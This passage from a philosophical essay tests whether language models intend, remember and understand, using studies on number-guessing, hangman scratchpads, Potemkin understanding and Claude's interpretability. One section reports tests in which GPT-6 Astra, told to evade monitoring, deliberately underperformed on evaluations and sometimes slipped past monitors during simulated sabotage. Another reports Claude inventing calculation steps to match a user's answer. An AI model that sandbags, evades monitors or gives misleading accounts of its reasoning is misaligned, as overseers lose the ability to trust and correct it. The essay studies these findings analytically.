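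The network computes activity for each earlier word and uses it to produce later ones, so the model is doing more than rereading a transcript, which anybody could do. The inserted "bread" shows that this activity can carry something that isn't in the text. A reader who commented on *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* doubted this because they had thought that a model generates each reply separately. In practice, the company that runs a model may save the earlier activity or recompute it from the transcript. Because the activity at each word depends only on the text up to that point, both methods give practically the same activity unless somebody has tampered with the network.

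A person who forgot a conversation and then read a transcript of it wouldn't thereby remember it. By the same standard, a model remembers a conversation if the company has saved the activity but not if the company has recomputed it. This is odd, because the model would say the same things either way. Martin and Deutscher designed their condition for creatures with a single continuous brain, and it doesn't apply neatly to a system that can return to exactly the state it was in before.

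External records are more like a diary. An agent that ordered stock this morning may read in a file that it checked the storeroom first. The check caused the note, which now causes the agent to claim that it checked. As with a person's diary, the note entitles the agent to say what it did, but not to say "I remember". Another program could also have written the note, and the agent might have no way to find out.

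### Thinking of a number

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can keep a choice to themselves, as people can. They asked 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. After a standard acknowledgement that the model had thought of one, they asked whether it was a particular number. They ran 200 separate conversations for each of the ten numbers.

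A model may favour some numbers over others, but if it always chooses one and answers honestly, the probabilities of a "yes" must add up to 1:

*P*(yes to 1) + *P*(yes to 2) + … + *P*(yes to 10) = 1.

If a model has chosen one of the ten numbers, its probabilities of answering "yes" to each should total 1, because the probability of "yes" to 7, for example, is the probability that it chose 7. Eleven of the models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, had totals of 0.05 or less. They answered "no" to nearly every number, as if they had chosen none. DeepSeek-R1 had a total of 0.64.

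A few models had totals close to 1, but this doesn't show that they had chosen a number. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085 for the numbers from 1 to 10, but 2.18 for 1 to 3 and 0.08 for 1 to 20. A total of 2.18 means that it answered "yes" to about two of the three numbers on average. Its answers probably depended on how likely a guess seemed, with a bias towards 7.

In another test, Huang and colleagues asked models to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other things, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average and completed only 13.5 per cent of games without a contradiction. Even when the researchers told it the object at each step, it completed only 21 per cent. Most of its failures therefore came from the comparisons themselves, so the game is weaker evidence about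 memory than the number test.

### What a private scratchpad changes

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can't keep a secret if it has only the public conversation to go on. In hangman, one player, the host, chooses a word and the other guesses its letters. Suppose the board shows two blanks followed by "zz", so the word could be "jazz" or "fuzz", and the other player guesses "j". The host must say yes if it chose "jazz" and no if it chose "fuzz", but the conversation so far is the same in both cases. A host that goes only by the conversation has no basis for answering differently, so it can't be right in both.

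The argument shows only that a model without private notes can't make a choice that could have gone otherwise and then stick to it. A model that chose "jazz" every time could work out its word again from the opening request and play without a mistake. A model that always thought of 7 would likewise pass the number test, with a total of 1.

Baldelli and colleagues tested four open models, two sizes each of GPT-OSS and Qwen3, in 50 games of hangman per model. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. A model passed if it said "yes" to the word it had revealed and "no" to the others. With only the public conversation, the models passed in 2 to 12 per cent of games. They passed in 82 to 98 per cent when they could keep their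 private reasoning between turns, and in 76 to 100 per cent when they could keep a short private note that they rewrote each turn. The researchers also describe failures at hangman in the ordinary chat versions of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

When a model with a scratchpad makes a choice, it leaves a lasting record that explains its later answers. Huang and colleagues call such methods a bypass, and compare them to letting children use calculators in arithmetic lessons. Whether the note is more like a memory or a diary depends on what we count as the system. If we count only the network, the note is outside the system, like a diary. If we also count a scratchpad that nothing else writes in, the note is as much inside the system as a memory trace is inside a brain. Including the scratchpad seems reasonable for a model that cannot do its job without its notes, but it would be hard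 to defend if the notes were in a shared file.

### Defining a concept and using it

The researchers who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku's rhymes also found some evidence of understanding. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model's features for Texas became active and led to "Austin". When they replaced these features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so it had first identified the state and then used that to find the capital.

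The researchers also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much the same features were active each time, while other features selected the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" found in an English prompt, the model gave the word for "cold" in each language. In Sellars's notation, the model seems to contain something that works as a •small• in all three languages.

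*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) presents the main evidence on the other side. It begins with why examinations work for people. A student who can define a haiku can almost always recognise one, because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. Somebody who thinks the middle line has eight syllables, for example, will get both the definition and the examples wrong. A *keystone* is a small set of questions about a concept, chosen so that any person who answers them all correctly will also apply the concept correctly everywhere else. A model might answer a keystone correctly and still go wrong elsewhere, in ways that no person would. The researchers call this *Potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

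"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time, but did much worse when they had to use a concept they had defined. They failed 40 per cent of the tasks that asked for a new example, and 40 per cent of those that asked them to edit one. For instance, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in such a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

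The researchers give a failure rate of 55 per cent for sorting examples, but the models gave a wrong answer a little over a quarter of the time. The researchers doubled the error rate so that random guessing would count as total failure. They did not give the tasks to a comparison group of people. They say that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, and illustrate this with examples. That is convincing for rhymes, but less so for some of the bias tasks, which used posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Two psychologists could agree on the definition of a bias and still disagree about whether a post shows it.

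A definition may be too easy a test, and perhaps we should credit a student with a concept only after she has used it a few times. When Mancoridis and colleagues counted only models that had both defined a concept and sorted several examples correctly, performance on further examples improved only modestly.

They then tested whether the models' concepts were merely slightly wrong or conflicted with each other. They asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and in a separate conversation asked the same model which it was. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. Two models that reason in writing before they answer, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.03 and 0.04. So by early 2025 some models showed almost none of this kind of conflict. But DeepSeek-R1 was no better than the other models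 at editing examples, which suggests that its answers could be consistent but wrong.

Inferentialism makes these results less surprising. Defining "slant rhyme" means going from one sign to others, but recognising a slant rhyme in a poem is an entry move, and someone could learn the first without the second. People nearly always learn both together, so in people one is good evidence of the other. If having a concept comes in degrees, a model that defines ABAB and sorts most examples correctly has part of the concept, though not the part a poet needs. The exact failure rates are poor evidence about the models of late 2026, but the warning against relying on definitions still applies.

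### Written reasoning and thinking out loud

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and users usually don't see all of it. This resembles what Sellars called thinking out loud, in which the spoken steps are themselves inferences and aren't addressed to anyone. If a model's written reasoning is like this, we can read some of its thinking directly.

Sometimes models clearly depend on the steps they write. Huang and colleagues asked models to think of four numbers and carry out a card-trick routine of shuffles and removals, which always leaves a number that matches one set aside earlier. Most models that answered without written reasoning succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which could keep track of the numbers because it writes out its steps, succeeded in all 150 trials.

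In other cases the model writes down steps to fit an answer it already has. The Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation involving the cosine of a large number, which the model couldn't work out, and mentioned that they had got 4. The model wrote down a value for the cosine that led to 4. The researchers traced its activity and found that it had worked backwards from their answer. A comment on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* points out that this resembles the planning of rhymes, because in both cases the model starts with an endpoint and then finds steps that lead there. A poet may do this, but someone who reasons this way has not inferred her conclusion from the steps she gives.

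Written reasoning has recently become a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that people can learn substantially less about what Astra is doing from its written reasoning than they could with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. In tests described in Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), researchers told Astra to evade monitoring. It could then deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and could sometimes get past monitors while carrying out simulated sabotage. OpenAI stresses that most of these tests pushed the model to hide what it was doing. It has found no evidence that Astra conceals its reasoning in text about something else, and says that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety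 restrictions.

Forkast links the change to *recurrent depth*, a design in which a network passes its activity through the same layers several times before producing the next word. More of the processing can then happen between words, where nobody can read it. Forkast also says that a measure of how well the model can control its written reasoning rose from 16.1 per cent for Sol to 60.9 per cent for Astra. This affects the comparison with Sellars, who held that people do not choose the moves they make in thinking out loud. If Astra can adjust its written reasoning to suit a monitor, the text is addressed to someone and becomes more like a witness's testimony, which may be true but which the witness has chosen to give.

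### Silent thoughts

Jones's theory was about people who act intelligently and say nothing, and researchers have begun to look for something similar in models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied Claude with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens averages the effects of a network's inner activity on its later output over many contexts. This picks out the concepts the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. The researchers call the activity for all these concepts together the *J-space*.

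Anthropic says that the J-space carries the intermediate steps when Claude reasons silently. Once "France" is active there, Claude can name the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers stopped Claude from using its J-space, it lost its more advanced abilities but still chatted normally and used correct grammar, so most of its fluent talk does not depend on the J-space.

This fits Jones's theory rather well. Ryle's followers would need only the model's readiness to say "France", but the researchers found that the state also affects what the model works out. However, the thoughts in Jones's theory have the form of sentences, while Anthropic's example is a single concept. Someone who has only "France" in mind has not yet thought anything true or false.

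The researchers compare the J-space to the *global workspace*, which some neuroscientists believe makes a small part of the brain's activity available for speech and deliberate reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache, who exchanged questions with one of the researchers during the work, discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Global workspace theory is about consciousness, but the norm-based account needs only the part about what the states do. Hugging Face's *J-Space* concludes that the results don't show whether Claude has experiences.

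Lindsey's experiments include an even simpler case of silent thought. He told models to copy a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. The pattern for aquariums was stronger when he told them to think about aquariums than when he told them not to. In Claude Opus 4.1 the pattern faded before the last layer, so it did not make the model more likely to write the word.

Jones also taught people to report their thoughts, which models do only occasionally. When Lindsey told Claude Opus 4.1 that he might insert a thought, it noticed and named the inserted concept about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an insertion, it never claimed to notice one. No model trained only to predict text correctly reported insertions more often than it gave false alarms. Sellars would have expected this, because he thought people can report their thoughts only after training.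 *Latent Introspection* describes a model that denied an insertion although its inner activity registered it. When the prompt included accurate information about how such introspection works, the model reported insertions 39.9 per cent of the time, up from 0.3 per cent, with hardly any more false alarms.

### What interpretationism says

In 2025 the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied *interpretationism* to language models. On this view, which is close to Dennett's, a thing has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. This makes the conditions for having an intention easier to meet. If the best explanation of Claude's couplet is that Claude meant to rhyme with "grab it", then Claude did mean to, whether it planned the word at the line break or found it at the last moment. An interpretationist can also say that a chatbot wants to help its users without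 first showing that its stated reasons are the real ones.

But an interpretationist need not attribute thoughts to a model in every case. No choice of number would explain why GPT-4.1 denied all ten, so an interpretationist has no reason to say that it was thinking of a number. The poem with the missing rhyme is harder to interpret. We might say that GPT-4o knows what ABAB means but is a careless poet, or that it doesn't quite know what ABAB means, and both explanations fit about equally well.

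The two accounts differ most where behaviour looks right but has the wrong causes. The man with the head injury describes the crash as well as someone who remembers it, and Claude's explanation that it carried the one is what an honest pupil would say. An interpretationist can count evidence about what caused these statements only if it helps to predict what the man or the model will do in other situations. On the norm-based account, this evidence matters because a person who says "I remember" or "I did it because" makes a claim about what produced her words, and loses the right to that claim if something else produced them.

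The table applies the conditions to the models in these experiments.

| State | Condition | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Does the job of "I shall", not "this will happen" | Claude judges whether it meant a word partly by its own earlier state | The earlier state may be only a prediction of the next word |
| | Tends to bring the action about | Inserted plans fixed the last word in 70 per cent of cases | Ma and Rui found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on such information |
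| | Adjusts means and other plans | Claude builds the line to suit the rhyme | The plan lasts for one line |
| | Gives the reasons that moved it | Claude sometimes drops a bizarre explanation | Claude invented reasons for an inserted word and misdescribed how it adds |
| | Treats failure as its own mistake | Claude disowns a word that it did not plan | A check for unlikely words could have the same result |
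| Memory | Represents a past event accurately | Models can report what a user said earlier | Most models in the number test denied nearly every number |
| | Witnessed the event or took part | True of the current conversation | False of most of what models learn in training |
| | Event left a state that produces the claim | Earlier activity affects later answers; private notes made hangman consistent | Companies may recompute the activity; other programs can write in shared files |
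| | Claims the event as its own past and withdraws errors | Models can tell a user's remarks from general knowledge | An agent may not know who wrote a note |
| Understanding | Continues correctly in new cases | Claude uses the same features for "small" in three languages | Models failed at 40 per cent of tasks that asked for new examples |
| | Tells correct from incorrect and corrects itself | o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 almost always agreed with their own examples | GPT-4o wrote a line that it could see did not rhyme |
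| | Uses the concept in reasoning | Replacing Texas with California changed Austin to Sacramento | Claude worked back from a user's answer and presented the steps as a calculation |
| | Succeeds from a lasting ability | Swapping features changes answers in predictable ways | Correct definitions did not reliably go with correct use |
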